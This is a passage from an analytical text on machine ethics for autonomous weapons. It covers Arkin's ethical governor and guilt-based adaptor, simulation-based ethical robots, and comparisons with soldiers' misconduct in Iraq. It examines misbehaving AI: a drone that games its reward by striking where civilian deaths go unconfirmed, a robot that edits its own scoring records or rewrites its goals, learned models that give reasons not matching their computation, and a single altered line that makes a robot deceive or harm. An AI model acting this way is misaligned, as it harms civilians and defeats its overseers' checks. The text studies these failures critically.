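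Each constraint is a short record with a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin, a description for human readers, a switch that marks it as active or inactive, and a logical form that the software can test. The group's main example is a ban on attacking cultural property. Its logical form has two conditions: the software has identified the target, and the target is close to a cultural landmark. If both are true, the robot may not attack.

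This version is broader than the law, which protects the landmark but doesn't give immunity to every soldier standing near it.

Prohibitions can come from the law of war or the rules of engagement, but obligations come only from the rules of engagement, since the law of war limits killing but doesn't require it. The design kept legal constraints in a long-term memory, which nobody could change without two-key permission, and mission rules in a short-term memory. A commander could therefore redraw the permitted area for the next day's flight but couldn't delete the rule protecting hospitals.

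Before each check, another part of the program turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into assertions, such as "the target is near a medical facility". The governor applies its constraints to these assertions, not to the camera images.

### The rule for opening fire

The governor allows an attack only if all of the following are true:

- The robot has authority to use lethal force, there is a military need to do so, and someone has assumed responsibility.
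- The software has identified the target with enough certainty.
- No active prohibition applies.
- At least one active obligation applies.
- Some combination of weapon and release position keeps the expected damage within a set limit.

If the prohibitions are *F*₁ to *F*ₘ and the obligations are *O*₁ to *O*ₙ, the third and fourth conditions together are:

(not *F*₁ and … and not *F*ₘ) and (*O*₁ or … or *O*ₙ)

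A single prohibition stops the robot from attacking, however many obligations require it to attack. If no prohibition or obligation applies, the robot holds fire, so the absence of a prohibition is never enough to permit an attack. This is stricter than the law of war, which lets an army attack any lawful target if the army respects the other rules.

The extra condition gives less protection when a commander writes the obligations more broadly. The simulations included the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged", which every enemy convoy satisfies automatically.

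The algorithm has a separate branch for a target who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. In that case, the robot treats the person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner.

An operator who takes responsibility can also override the governor. In an online survey by Arkin's project, 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. (The typical respondent was a young, educated man from the United States or Western Europe who liked robots, so the survey doesn't measure public opinion.) The governor gives a robot less than that right, because it blocks attacks that the robot's own software proposes, and the operator can overrule it.

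### Choosing a weapon and an aim point

If an attack passes the checks on prohibitions and obligations, the governor looks for a way to carry it out. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and goes through the release positions that would work. It discards any position that would break a prohibition, such as one where the blast would damage a hospital. From the rest, it keeps the position with the lowest estimated total damage.

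The governor then compares that total with a limit. A person has already rated the target's military necessity from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and a table specifies how much collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property, is allowed at each rating.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
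| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

If the damage is too high, the governor moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If every weapon fails, it blocks the attack. The main algorithm from 2009 went straight from this search to firing, even though the search could return a failure. The version Arkin, Ulam and Wagner published includes the missing step, so the robot holds fire if it can't achieve proportionality.

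The table serves the same purpose as *w*, the exchange rate between soldiers' and civilians' lives in the mortar example. The group called the table's values purely hypothetical. The top rating allows even high collateral damage, and the damage estimate includes enemy casualties, which the legal proportionality rule doesn't count.

### One target from start to finish

Suppose a drone with one bomb and one missile finds a rocket launcher parked between a small shrine and a farmhouse. Its designers have defined low collateral damage as no more than one expected civilian death and no serious damage to buildings. The governor would handle the attack as follows.

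1. A commander has authorised lethal force, accepted responsibility and given rocket launchers a necessity rating of 2. The table therefore allows low collateral damage at most.
2. The classifier identifies a rocket launcher with a certainty of 0.93. The threshold is 0.90, so the check continues. At 0.88, the drone would have held fire and perhaps flown round for a better view.
3. The software records that the launcher is inside the permitted area, that there is no hospital nearby and that the crew has not surrendered. The shrine is 150 metres away, just beyond the distance that counts as close to a landmark.
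4. No prohibition applies.
5. The rules of engagement include an obligation to attack rocket launchers, so one obligation applies.
6. The bomb would destroy the launcher from any of three release positions. The first would kill an expected 0.6 civilians but damage the shrine, which a prohibition rules out. The other two would kill an expected three and five civilians in the farmhouse, which is above the limit.
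7. The missile would work from two positions, with 1.4 and 0.4 expected civilian deaths and no serious damage to buildings. The governor chooses the second position and lets the drone fire.

If the rules of engagement had not mentioned rocket launchers, the process would have stopped at step 5. If the shrine had been missing from the drone's map, the first bomb position would have appeared to break no rule and to stay within the limit, so the governor would have approved it without trying the missile. The drone would have destroyed the shrine and logged the attack as lawful.

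### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, its simulator for autonomous robots. In the two best-documented scenarios, a drone armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs flew a set route through two kill zones, the areas where it had permission to attack. It could attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, all of which had fairly low military necessity.

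In the first scenario, loosely based on a real event, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. When the control software proposed an attack, the governor matched the cemetery to the rule on cultural landmarks, blocked the attack and reported which rule had applied.

Many people would agree with this result, but probably not because a cemetery is a landmark. They might object to bombing mourners, or worry that the soldiers' families were there too. Neither consideration affected the result. If the same mourners had been walking along an empty road inside the kill zone, the rule about landmarks would not have protected them.

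In the second scenario, an enemy convoy had a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. No prohibition ruled out the convoy as a target, and the obligation to attack convoys applied. The governor rejected a bomb release that would have damaged the hospital. It then found a release position that would spare both buildings, though the bomb might kill anyone in the taxi, and approved the attack.

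The published procedure for choosing a weapon starts with the most effective one and stops at the first that passes. In the group's invented statistics, a bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy but could kill civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had only a 20 per cent chance of success but could kill civilians only up to 20 feet away. The procedure would approve the bomb without comparing it with the missile.

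If each of the drone's four missiles had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent, though in reality the convoy would probably scatter after the first shot. For a target of low importance, an attacker who was really trying to spare civilians might accept those odds, and the principle of double intention that Arkin adopted seems to favour that choice. Waiting for the taxi to leave might have been better still, but the search considered only weapons, firing patterns and release positions.

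### Facts and rules supplied in advance

The simulations showed that the logic worked as designed in the chosen scenes, but not how often a drone with this governor would kill the wrong people, because the researchers supplied the facts themselves, as in the other early prototypes. Arkin and his co-authors acknowledged that accurate identification was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", though they expected machines to surpass humans at it eventually.

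The governor doesn't assess military advantage either. Arkin told Weng in an interview (*Technical challenges in machine ethics*, 2017) that a human rates the military necessity of each target, and the governor has no way to check the rating.

In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of the field, Nallur (2020) says that no known governor could make the inference needed to assess proportionality. That seems right if assessing proportionality means judging what a target is worth. Arkin's prototype avoids that judgement by using a table. An advantage of the table is that a lawyer can read it and object to a particular entry.

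According to Nallur, a system that satisfies a constraint is mathematically certain never to enter the state it forbids. But this guarantee applies only to the state as the software represents it. A governor that blocks every attack on anything marked as a hospital can still allow an attack on a new hospital that hasn't been marked yet.

The designers also have to decide beforehand which rules to include, and Nallur considers this a significant problem. Suppose the rocket launcher is parked on a dam above a town. If nobody wrote a constraint about dams, no prohibition applies. The damage estimate would miss the people in the path of the flood, because it counts only those within the blast radius.

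Arkin's algorithm resolves conflicts between rules easily because it always permits holding fire. A prohibition therefore overrides any obligation to attack, even when attacking would save lives. If gunmen beside a mosque were shooting at fleeing families, a governor with the landmark rule would block an attack on the gunmen for as long as they stayed there, because it cannot take into account the deaths that the attack would prevent.

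In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin called the work "very preliminary and subject to major revision". He said the remaining "daunting problems" included translating international law into a form machines can use and recognizing combatants.

Arkin told Weng that the group tried to capture only the laws of war relevant to narrow tasks, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He would use these robots only in high-intensity fighting between states, not in counter-insurgency. This would rule out many of the places where soldiers find it hardest to tell who is a civilian.

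### Functional morality or a long list of rules

Arkin's defence makes the governor look rather like operational morality. If a robot works only where its designers know which rules will matter, they have foreseen its situations, at least in outline. The governor's check for landmarks also works much like the drone's search for a red cross emblem.

The search for a weapon and a release position, by contrast, estimates how many civilians each option would kill, and the robot acts differently depending on those estimates. This is enough for functional morality as defined earlier. The programmers wrote a procedure for finding a response, rather than a specific response for a convoy between a hospital and a taxi.

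The governor has some of the capacities that a purely operational robot lacks. It evaluates consequences, but only those of an attack. It determines which rules apply only by matching them to assertions that other software has produced, and its designers fixed the order in which the rules rank. So the governor seems to be a large operational system with a small functional part, and how well that part works is limited by the accuracy of its estimates of who is nearby.

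Arkin thinks a robot in war doesn't need much moral reasoning of its own, because the law already contains it. He and his co-authors chose a simple form of logic because they considered the law and the rules of engagement relatively clear about what is required and forbidden. They even contend that a robot that strictly obeys these rules shows compassion, since lawmakers have written compassion into the law.

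That last claim is hard to accept. The depot robot calls a guard when an intruder raises his hands, and nobody would call it compassionate for that, though its designers may have been compassionate when they wrote the rule. *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* uses Arkin's architecture to illustrate autonomy that falls short of moral autonomy, which it argues would also need a motivational component. But a governor could achieve the project's purpose of saving civilians without that component.

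### Later governors

Arkin told Weng that his group never intended the prototype for use in the field and that the project ended around 2010. He then adapted the governor for care robots in work with Tufts University, funded by the US National Science Foundation. People with Parkinson's disease can lose control of their facial muscles, so their carers miss the expressions they would normally rely on, and the relationship can deteriorate.

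The "intervening" governor monitors the patient and the carer instead of a weapon. It looks for signs of trouble, such as shouting or one person starting to leave the room, and responds with words or gestures. Its rules come from occupational therapy guides instead of the law of war. In early 2017, Arkin's group was testing it with people aged 50 or over but not yet with patients.

This version can start an action as well as block one. Dennis and Fisher call this proactivity and point out that most ethical reasoning systems lack it, since they can only veto or rank options from other software. If all the options are bad, vetoing them all leaves the robot doing nothing.

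Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory tried to deal with this by adding a "consequence engine". It simulates what the robot and the people around it are likely to do next, then scores each of the robot's options by how close it would bring anyone to danger. If a person is walking towards a hazard, the robot can abandon its task to intercept them. The researchers later wanted the ethical layer to request more options when the available ones were not good enough.

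They also tested a version based on Asimov's laws on a small humanoid robot. It gave the largest penalty to breaking the First Law and smaller penalties to breaking the other two. Nallur warns that this approach is extremely fragile, because one mistyped number could reverse the robot's priorities without causing a program error.

Formal verification can catch some mistakes of this sort. To verify the first Bristol engine, Dennis, Fisher and the roboticist Alan Winfield had to replace its numerical scores with explicit comparisons of who would be harmed and how badly. ETHAN, the aircraft system with the fixed ranking of principles, used such comparisons from the start. Arkin's governor should be fairly easy to verify in the same way, since its checks are already in logical form.

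More recently, Arkin returned to weapons in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written with Wagner and colleagues and funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The paper proposes testing autonomous weapons and giving them a readiness score. A score of 0 means that a proposed use would be illegal, 1 means that it meets the legal minimum, and higher numbers mean that it improves on that minimum. An added letter can mark conduct beyond what the law requires, such as deliberate efforts to reduce civilian deaths.

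Their example is the same convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi, but they plan to simulate many variants of the mission and score the weapon's behaviour in each. This would be a much harder test than the original demonstration, because a governor that spares the hospital in one layout might not spare it if it were closer to the convoy or missing from the map.

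## Robots that learn and correct their own conduct

Arkin's governor checks attacks before they happen but does not use the results of earlier attacks, so it can keep making the same mistake. The stronger kind of functional morality would require it to correct such mistakes.

Engineers have made some progress on robots that correct their own conduct. Some robots revise their plans after simulating the consequences, and Arkin's group designed one that gives up weapons after doing unexpected harm. A more ambitious idea is for a robot to learn new standards of conduct from experience.

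### Simulating consequences before acting

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested whether a robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory could put itself at risk to save another. The robot used the simulation-based consequence engine described earlier.

They explained the robot's choice with a simplified example in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The software rates the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

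| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action least dangerous for the person. Here it turns right and risks a slow collision, because the collision would keep the person out of the hole.

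The tests with real robots used e-pucks, which are small and fairly simple mobile robots, and a virtual hole 60 cm square. One e-puck had the consequence engine and a goal on the far side of the hole. Another, standing in for a human, drove straight ahead and swerved around obstacles but couldn't detect the hole. The first robot could save it only by getting in its way and making it swerve.

Every half second, the software simulated the rescuer's possible moves. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each half second, enough to forecast about 30 moves for 10 seconds each. According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), each move's score was a weighted sum of how close it took the rescuer to its goal, how close it took the rescuer to the "humans", and whether it left any of them in danger.

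The robot avoided the hole every time when it was alone and rescued the "human" every time when one was present. Winfield and colleagues then added a second "human" at the same distance from the hole and ran the test 33 times. According to Winfield's (2014) blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot*, the robot saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in three runs and neither in 14.

In those 14 runs, the robot had enough time to save one "human". The videos showed what Winfield calls dithering, in which the robot started towards one, detected the danger to the other, turned round, and reached neither in time.

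The researchers deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write one. But even without a moral reason to prefer one over the other, a rule to stick with the first choice would probably have saved somebody in most of the failed runs. The robot failed because it changed its plan too easily and lost time with each change.

The robot also relied on an external tracking system for everyone's position and on a simulator that ran on a laptop. The researchers had programmed its model of the arena in advance, so it couldn't respond to changes in its surroundings. It revised its plans but didn't learn from its failures, so after failing 14 times, it would have been just as likely to dither on the next run.

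Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the method to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. Their software needed models of the robot's controls, the world and the human. They expected the human to be the hardest to model, but thought a simple model would be enough for robots with narrow jobs, including military ones. In four experiments with simple scenarios, the robot protected a second NAO that stood in for a person.

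It is hard to know how far this would carry over to war. The stand-in for a person walked towards one of two tables, whereas a real person who hears a drone might run, hide or go back for a child. Dennis and Fisher also point out that simulation can predict physical safety but can't help assess risks to someone's free will. An armed robot would have a similar problem with legal status, because predicting well where a man will walk doesn't establish whether he has surrendered.

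### One changed line of code

A robot that can predict harm in order to prevent it can also use the prediction to cause harm. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with a game for two NAO robots. The floor had two buttons, one of which earned a reward and the other a penalty. The robot playing the human didn't know which was which, but the robot acting as its assistant did.

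The assistant had five options: do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. For each option, its software predicted where both robots would end up. It then converted each robot's distance *d* from the wrong button, in metres, into a score between 0 and 1:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, while one a metre away scores more than 0.99.

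The helpful version of the assistant chose the option with the best score for the "human". When the "human" headed for the wrong button, the assistant pointed to the right one. The researchers then changed only the line of code that determined which score to maximise. When the assistant maximised its own score, it went to the right button itself, even if it blocked the "human" on the way. When it maximised the negative of the "human's" score, it pointed to the wrong button whenever the "human" was about to choose correctly.

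In weapons, too, an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill is equally useful to software that minimises the number and software that maximises it.

In the 2018 version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield described how such a change might happen outside a laboratory. A dishonest manufacturer could make the change, a user or technician could choose the wrong settings, or a hacker could alter a whole fleet at once. They thought that robots should have no ethics settings that users can adjust, but that leaving these out wouldn't stop a determined hacker. They concluded that the risk raised serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

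That conclusion is less convincing for weapons than for driverless cars. An armed robot without ethical rules is already dangerous, and leaving the rules out would give a hacker less to disable. The risk of tampering is a better argument against arming the robot than against giving it ethical rules. Armies also can't fix every setting permanently, because soldiers have to update the rules of engagement.

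As a safeguard, a robot could check its rules against a secure server. In the 2016 version of the paper, a robot that failed the check would shut down. In the 2018 version, it would keep operating without its ethical rules. Continuing to operate might be reasonable for a car that still has ordinary safety features, but a weapon that failed the check should at least stop firing.

### A robot that gives up its weapons

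Arkin's ethical adaptor, a companion to the governor, reacts after harm has happened. Before a strike, the governor estimates the likely damage. Afterwards, the robot makes a second estimate from its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. If the second estimate exceeds the first by more than a set margin, the adaptor raises a number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they don't claim that the robot feels anything. Criticism from operators can also raise this number.

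They adapted the calculation from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty. Leaving out a threshold that people set for each robot, the increase after a strike in their simulation was:

*a* × (∞ × *F* + 1 × *N* + 50 × *X* + 25 × *D*)

Here *F* is the number of friendly casualties and *N* the number of civilian casualties. *X* and *D* measure how far civilian casualties and damage to buildings went beyond what the target's importance allowed. The factor *a* is 1 for a mission of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same harm produces less guilt on a mission of higher military necessity.

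The design groups weapons by destructive power and gives each group a guilt threshold, with the lowest thresholds for the most destructive weapons. Once guilt passes a group's threshold, the adaptor disables that group for the rest of the mission. At maximum guilt, it disables every weapon, though the robot can still do jobs such as reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission. The robot gets its weapons back only after people have reviewed its conduct, or if an operator overrides the adaptor and takes responsibility for the override.

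In the published simulation, an unmanned helicopter carried guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then found that the bomb had killed two civilians, and the helicopter detected a badly damaged building nearby. The adaptor counted each of the two underestimates as one step:

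0.75 × (0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This was enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacked its next target with Hellfires and again caused more civilian casualties than it had estimated. Guilt reached the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disabled all the weapons.

The number of civilians killed added only 1.5 points to the first total, while the underestimates added 56.25, so the adaptor responds mostly to harm beyond what the robot predicted. If a strike killed ten civilians and the robot had predicted ten, its own assessment would add no guilt. By contrast, a single friendly casualty would disable every weapon. Arkin and colleagues say they chose these numbers arbitrarily to show that the mechanism worked, but someone would have to choose real values before an army could use it.

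The simulated helicopter also harmed more civilians after the adaptor had intervened. A smaller weapon has a smaller blast, but the software that aims it may still be wrong about who is nearby. The drone described earlier that overlooks people indoors would, with an adaptor, repeat its mistake with one weapon after another until it had none left. Other drones running the same software could then make the same mistake, because each would start the day with no recorded guilt and all its weapons available.

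The design included a review after the mission to find the cause of an error. This review could add new prohibitions to the robot's rules, but the group had not built it.

The adaptor's great advantage is that it doesn't need to identify what went wrong. Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot that can stop using its weapons after unexpected events is better than one that can't. This seems right for a drone that hunts for targets, but the ability would be dangerous in a ship's anti-missile gun.

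### Learning standards from experience

Wallach and Allen divide ways of building moral machines into top-down and bottom-up. A top-down designer starts with a moral theory or a set of rules and writes software to apply it. A bottom-up designer lets the machine try different actions and rewards it when it behaves well, so it develops its own patterns of conduct.

Lin and colleagues describe several bottom-up methods. Engineers can adjust a system by trial and error until it performs well. They can also imitate evolution by testing many versions of a program, combining and modifying the best ones, and testing again. Alan Turing, the mathematician, suggested a third method in 1950, which is to build a simple learning machine and educate it as one would a child.

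All these methods need a way to score behaviour. An engineer who wants to breed the most moral robots must already be able to measure how moral each one is. Lin and colleagues raise this as a problem for evolution, but it applies just as much to rewards and education. They also found that bottom-up systems work best with one clear goal and become less reliable with several goals or confusing information. A robot that has to destroy targets and spare civilians under fire has more than one goal and must work with confusing information.

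A robot can also learn from human judgements instead of the results of its own actions. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, a program that worked out a general principle from medical ethicists' answers about what should happen in a set of invented cases. It scores two options on features such as privacy and patient safety, then compares the differences. For example, it might choose an option that is much worse for privacy if the alternative is slightly worse for safety.

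Researchers later connected GenEth to a simulated NAO robot that had to choose among six actions, such as charging its battery or reminding a patient to take medicine. The robot could explain each choice by citing the scores and the principle. Another approach is to compare new dilemmas with stored ones. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes a program by Ashley and McLaren that does this for dilemmas about whether to tell the truth.

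An army could ask military lawyers to judge hypothetical strikes in the same way, which would give the robot a standard without requiring real deaths. But the robot could only be as good as the lawyers' answers and the range of cases they judged.

### The virtuous robot

In the long term, Lin and colleagues would base their hybrid of fixed rules and learning on virtue ethics, a tradition dating from Aristotle that gives character priority over individual acts. People acquire virtues through practice, and many depend on a person's role. Good eyesight, for instance, is a virtue in a rifleman.

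A virtuous military robot would be fierce towards enemies, helpful to allies and reliable at telling them apart, even in situations its programmers never foresaw. Part of its character would come from a neural network, which learns general responses from many examples, much as people acquire habits. The virtues would also serve as explicit standards for evaluating and explaining the robot's actions, because a network's outputs come without reasons.

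Lin and colleagues think this should interest armies because a stable character would let officers rely on the robot. However, the robot's character may change if it keeps learning, so officers would need some reason to keep trusting it.

Roles don't provide a complete standard either. Lin and colleagues admit that having no conscience might look like a virtue in a hitman, so they require a true virtue to contribute to human flourishing as a whole. A programmer would find that requirement at least as hard to specify as "excessive" harm.

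In the near term, the robot's virtuous character would mostly consist of obeying the law of war, as described earlier. This is very different from virtue ethics, whose supporters doubt that any set of rules can determine the right action in every case. Winfield, in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, thinks it is much harder to see how to build a robot with virtue ethics than one that estimates consequences.

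### Learned systems since 2008

Lin and colleagues considered the learning techniques of 2008 too weak to teach a robot morality. Machine learning has since become a common way to build software, including the image recognition in armed drones. Developers of language models use something close to the bottom-up approach, in which people rate a model's answers and training adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer.

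This has made the old problem of scoring behaviour a practical one, because raters may reward an answer that only looks right. A language model can now give a reason for its choice, but that reason may not describe the computation that produced the choice.

Engineers often train and test a neural network, then stop changing it before anyone uses it. A drone with such a network doesn't correct the behaviour it has learned, so the spread of machine learning has not by itself produced the stronger kind of functional morality.

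### Feedback from a battlefield

In Arkin's simulation, some of the feedback came from soldiers who reached the site and found the dead civilians. Without their feedback, the adaptor would have counted only the building, and guilt would have risen by 18.75 instead of 57.75.

Suppose a drone makes 200 strikes and 20 of them kill civilians. Troops inspect 20 of the 200 sites and find civilian deaths at two. If the software counts the uninspected sites as successes, it will calculate an error rate of 1 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. Counting only the inspected sites gives the right answer in this case, but troops mostly reach places near their own lines, so the software would get little data on strikes deep in enemy territory.

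Even a correct report of a death may not identify the mistake that caused it. The cause could be a wrong label, a bad damage estimate, an outdated map or a commander who rated the target too highly. If the robot changes the wrong part of its software in response, its conduct may get worse.

Another danger is that an enemy could disarm a robot with false reports that it had killed civilians. Arkin's design allows only operators and other friendly personnel to criticize the robot's conduct, which reduces this risk but excludes the people most likely to know who died.

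Learning from mistakes is also much less acceptable when the mistakes are killings. A program can harmlessly lose millions of games of Go while it learns to play. If a fault makes a robot kill civilians in one strike out of 200, the first such deaths will come after 200 strikes on average. That one strike would be too little evidence to tell whether the fault occurs at that rate, half that rate or twice that rate, so the robot would have to kill more civilians to measure its error rate.

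Engineers can avoid some of this by letting the robot practise in simulation, or by having it propose targets while people make the decisions. They could then study every disagreement without anyone dying from the robot's errors. But the robot would learn most about situations that the simulator or the human decisions covered, whereas the reason for self-correction is to handle situations that nobody foresaw.

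### Deciding what stays fixed

A robot that can revise its own standards can make them worse as well as better. Suppose it receives a reward for each vehicle it destroys and a penalty for each *confirmed* civilian death. It could raise its score by being more careful, or by attacking where nobody will confirm the deaths. Nallur makes the underlying point that when a machine learns from rewards, its designers can only reward what they can express in terms of what the machine observes.

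Lin and colleagues use the word "rampancy" for a robot that overwrites its basic programming and replaces its mission with new goals, and give the film *Stealth* as an example. The drone with the badly chosen reward shows that a robot could depart from its designers' intentions even without rampancy, simply by learning what it was trained to learn.

Designers therefore have to prevent the robot from changing some parts of itself. The ban on attacking civilians is an obvious candidate. So are the records of past strikes, the method for scoring them, and the controls that disable weapons, because a robot that could edit any of these could appear to improve without changing its conduct. With these parts fixed, the robot could still learn to recognise objects, predict blast damage and find safer ways to attack.

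One simple rule is to let the robot tighten its restrictions on its own but never loosen them. Arkin's adaptor works this way during a mission. The rule suits attack drones better than defensive guns. Over time it could also make a robot too cautious to be useful, so people would need a way to relax the restrictions.

Keeping a robot's rules fixed is not enough if the robot can change how it applies them. For example, a ban on attacking hospitals could stay in the software unchanged while a learned classifier gradually stopped recognising hospital tents as hospitals. If the robot then bombed a field hospital, its software would not detect a violation. To prevent this, engineers would need to retest the whole robot after each change, not just confirm that its rules were intact.

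That is a strong reason to make changes between missions, with people approving each one. The robot could collect evidence and suggest corrections, but it would no longer fully correct itself, and any fault would remain until the review was complete. In the meantime, it could stop using the weapons involved, as Arkin's adaptor would require once the robot's guilt value was high enough.

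## Comparing robots with human soldiers and testing them

Before an army approves a robot or an update to one, it has to decide how well the robot must behave. No robot or human soldier would meet a standard of perfect conduct. Arkin asks only that robots break the law of war and the rules of engagement less often than human soldiers do in comparable circumstances.

Soldiers break the rules so often that Lin and colleagues think their conduct "appears to be a low standard to satisfy", though an important one. Suppose that soldiers would unlawfully kill 100 civilians in a campaign and robots would kill 60. An army that kept using soldiers until it had a faultless robot would then kill 40 more civilians in that campaign than if it had used the robots. In practice, it is difficult to find out either number.

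### Why robots might behave better

Arkin is optimistic partly because robots feel no fear, anger or frustration and have no need to protect themselves. Heavy losses can make soldiers want revenge, but a robot will apply the same rules after such losses as before. Lin and colleagues add that robots don't suffer from fatigue or lack of sleep.

Arkin also hopes that robots can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into what they already believe. He cites the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone on board. But software can make a similar mistake if its designers give too much weight to an initial estimate that an aircraft is hostile.

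Arkin also expects robots to carry better sensors, such as radar that penetrates walls, and to combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Robots could also record and report war crimes by the soldiers beside them, which might deter some of these crimes. Lin and colleagues worry that this could damage trust within a squad.

Some causes of war crimes remain when a robot does the fighting. Arkin's list includes unclear orders, the lack of a clearly defined enemy and pressure to produce a high body count, all of which could affect how people program and use a robot. He rightly says that genocidal thinking and the wish to punish a population are alien to artificial intelligence, but a commander who wants to punish a village could still send robots to do it.

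The robots would also lack the reluctance to fight that sometimes holds soldiers back. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, of whom only 15 per cent had fired at the enemy in an engagement, although 80 per cent had had the chance. He presents this figure, which historians have disputed, as evidence of how hard it is to make people fight. The same reluctance may protect civilians when an officer gives a criminal order.

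### What American soldiers reported in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers' conduct is a US Army survey, the Office of the Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The Army's researchers questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, according to Harben's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007). About 10 per cent admitted hitting or kicking a non-combatant or damaging Iraqi property when it wasn't necessary.

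*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives more detailed figures for the soldiers, and figures from a second survey in 2007.

| What soldiers reported | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
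| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 11% | 8% |
| Their unit ignored the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 6% | 5% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |

In Arkin's list of the 2006 findings, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. More than a quarter of each group had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond, despite ethics training, so unforeseen situations are a problem for people as well as robots.

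The published figures don't fully agree. Arkin's list implies that 55 per cent of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, compared with 44 per cent in the table. For needless damage to property, he gives 43 per cent, compared with 31 per cent from Warner and colleagues. Different ways of counting unanswered questions might explain the gap. On either set of figures, a large share of soldiers would not commit to reporting a killing.

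In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, however, the Army's acting surgeon general said that the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. This is hard to reconcile with the soldiers' own admissions, or with the finding that those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants.

The Office of the Surgeon General's report on the 2007 survey, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008), states that nobody had validated the ethics questions. Both surveys concentrated on combat units, and local medical staff and leaders chose who took part, so the percentages don't describe all American soldiers in Iraq.

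### From a survey to an error rate

The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall short of the rules, but it can't serve as the human baseline in Arkin's comparison. Most of the misconduct in the table, such as cursing at or kicking someone, is something a drone can't do. A drone's characteristic failure is attacking the wrong person by mistake, and the table doesn't show how often soldiers do that.

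The percentages are also of soldiers, not of encounters. Suppose each soldier had 200 encounters with civilians, and all the soldiers were equally likely to misbehave. If 13 per cent of them damaged property at least once, the chance of a soldier doing so in any one encounter was about 0.07 per cent, or 1 in 1,400. A robot that did wrong in 1 per cent of encounters would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one violation over 200 encounters, so it would do worse than the soldiers even though 1 per cent is lower than 13 per cent.

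### Which soldiers, and with what help

Soldiers' conduct varies greatly with the fighting around them. Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat was the strongest predictor of unethical behaviour. Post-traumatic stress disorder was not a significant predictor once they had taken combat into account. Arkin cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which all the men who had been in heavy combat, and 8 per cent of those who had been in light combat, had seen atrocities or had abetted or taken part in the murder of non-combatants. These figures include men who only saw atrocities, so they aren't rates of misconduct, but they suggest that comparing a robot on a quiet border with infantry in a besieged town would be misleading.

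Training matters too. In the winter of 2007–08, an American division in Iraq gave its troops a session of 60 to 90 minutes in which their own leaders showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and discussed what the characters should have done. Warner and colleagues surveyed a sample of 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training and a sample of 421 about three months after it. The share who reported damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent.

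The film session may not account for all of the improvement. There was no untrained group for comparison, and the soldiers had recently learned which answers their leaders wanted. The second survey also came late in the deployment, and the Office of the Surgeon General had found that conduct tended to improve in the last four months. Even so, an army can apparently change the human baseline. A robot with a comparable rate of 8 per cent would do better than the brigade did before training but worse than it did afterwards.

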